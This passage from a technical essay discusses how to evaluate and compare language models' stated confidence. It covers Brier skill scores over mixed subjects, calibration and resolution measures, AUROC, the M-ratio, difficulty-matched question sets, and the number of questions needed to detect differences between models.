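The mix of questions also affects the skill score. Hamill and Juras (2006) list the Brier skill score among the measures that can misstate the skill of weather forecasts when evaluators pool places with different climates. Suppose a model always states 90% on geography and 10% on chemistry, and is right at those rates. Its skill score is 0 on each subject but 0.64 on an equal number of questions from both. The 0.64 reflects a real ability, because the model states lower confidence in the subject where it is less accurate. But it states the same confidence for right and wrong chemistry answers, so someone who only asks about chemistry gets no benefit. An evaluator who cares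 about such users should calculate skill within each subject.

Raw Brier scores from mixed tests can also understate skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who always states the base rate scores about 0.149. One who answers every rare-event question perfectly, and states the base rate on the others, improves that only to 0.125. Because scores depend so heavily on the questions' base rates, ranges such as the 0.15 to 0.20 that *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* quotes for expert human forecasters are poor benchmarks for a model that answered other questions.

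A skill score of 0.31 also doesn't mean that a model achieved 31% of what was possible for it. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* argues that uncertainty outside a forecaster's control often makes a perfect score impossible. If U can only tell easy questions from hard ones, 0.31 is the highest score it can get on that test.

### Separate measures

Evaluators can also report calibration and resolution separately. The calibration term and ECE each have the same units at any accuracy. Resolution is harder to compare because its maximum, z̄(1 − z̄), falls from 0.25 at 50% accuracy to 0.09 at 90%. AUROC doesn't have that limit, and *PredictaBoard* recommends it for comparing models of different accuracy. AUROC still depends on the questions, because a test with many trivial and many impossible ones makes it easier to rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

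Measuring discrimination and calibration separately can show why a model has a low skill score. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models saw evidence about scientific hypotheses and stated how likely the hypotheses were. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but neither had a significantly better Brier score than a forecaster who always stated the base rate. The paper attributes this mainly to poor calibration. The stated probabilities were generally too low, and telling the models to start from 50% helped somewhat. The models were judging supplied hypotheses rather than their own answers, but the same pattern in stated confidence would call for remapping the numbers, not for a better model.

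The log score's counterpart to normalized resolution is the information that confidence gives about correctness, divided by the entropy of the model's accuracy. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) computed this ratio from the token probabilities of four open models on TriviaQA. The least accurate model, Llama-3-8B-Base (47.8%), had the highest ratio, 0.300, and the most accurate, Gemma-2-9B (62.7%), had the lowest, 0.151.

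An earlier version of that paper ranked Mistral-7B first. Its grading program often rejected right answers that came inside a longer sentence, and some models write longer answers than others. After Cacioli corrected this, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points and the model dropped to third. A grader that makes more errors on one model's answers than on another's can distort a comparison between them on any measure.

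Psychologists use a measure called the M-ratio for the same purpose. It is meta-d′ divided by d′, where d′ measures how well a person tells two kinds of thing apart, and meta-d′ is the d′ that would explain the person's confidence ratings if the ratings used all the available information. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) explains that the ratio is 1 if the ratings reflect all the information behind the answers, and below 1 if some is lost. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends the approach where possible, but acknowledges that recent work disputes whether the ratio is independent of performance. Cacioli dropped the M-ratio because it requires a choice between two options, and on open questions it comes out near 1 by construction.

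### Matching without selecting by outcome

The most direct way to find out whether a model's stated confidence reflects the limits of its ability is to test it on questions near those limits. An evaluator can estimate from earlier samples how often each model gets each question right, then give each model a set of questions that it should get right about half the time. The outcomes to be scored aren't used to select the questions, so a model still gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. On such sets, U would keep its ECE of 0, K would have 0.10 and J would have 0.30. This separates J from U, whereas reweighting penalizes them both.

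The question sets should have the same spread of difficulty as well as the same average. If a model has exactly a 50% chance of answering each question in a set correctly, its stated confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Separating them is easy if the set contains only questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong. The models also answer different questions, so differences in subject can affect the comparison, and the result doesn't show which model is more useful on an ordinary mix of questions.

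Another option is to compare only models that are about equally accurate. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) did this with five pairs, each with one model trained to predict the next word and one trained to fill in missing words. When accuracy is nearly equal, z̄(1 − z̄) is too, so a difference in Brier score has to come from calibration or resolution. The next-word models' Brier scores were often better by 0.1 to 0.2. The paper took confidence from the models' internal probabilities, but the design works as well for stated confidence when suitable pairs exist.

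### How many questions a comparison needs

Luck can mostly decide even a fair comparison. MacKay imagines events that each have a 50% chance of happening, one forecaster who states 50%, and another who states 60%. The second forecaster's expected Brier loss is only 0.01 higher, while the loss on a single event varies by about 0.1 by chance. The worse forecaster therefore has a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 events and a 2% chance after 400. MacKay once won his department's World Cup tournament, over 64 matches, by 0.002, and concludes that he was probably lucky.

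The best way to compare two forecasters who predict the same events is to average the difference between their losses on each event. MacKay proves that the standard deviation of this average is less than δ/√N, where δ is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of forecasts and N is the number of events. If the forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, an average difference in loss of more than 0.02 over 100 events is unlikely to be due to chance.

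That bound doesn't apply to language models that choose their own answers, because one model can be right where the other is wrong. Suppose two models always state 90%, so δ is 0. Each is right on 80% of the questions, and on 20% of the questions only one of them is right. Their losses differ by 0.80 on each of those questions, so the difference has a standard deviation of 0.36 per question. The average difference over 200 questions still has a standard error of 0.025.

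An evaluator can estimate the standard deviation s from the paired differences. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the average difference is s/√N. Dividing the average difference by this standard error gives the statistic for what economists call the Diebold–Mariano test. The test needs about (2.8s/D)² questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference D at the 5% significance level.

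| Standard deviation of the paired differences | To detect 0.05 | To detect 0.02 | To detect 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 31 | 196 | 784 |
| 0.20 | 125 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 0.36 | 406 | 2,540 | 10,161 |

Pairing the questions reduces the number needed. If the two models in the last example had answered separate sets of questions, detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 4,000 questions each instead of about 2,500. Even with pairing, very small differences take far more questions to detect. With a standard deviation of 0.2, establishing a gap of 0.001 would take over 300,000 questions, and the gap between the two leaders on ConfidenceBench is smaller than that.

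ECE and skill scores are not simple averages of losses, so this formula doesn't apply to them. An evaluator can instead resample the questions many times, keeping both models' answers to a question together, and recalculate everything each time, as Yang and colleagues did. Their controls also reduce the effective sample size. Reweighting usually left the equivalent of about 90% of the answers, but in the worst case only 14%, or 29 answers on a test of 200 questions.
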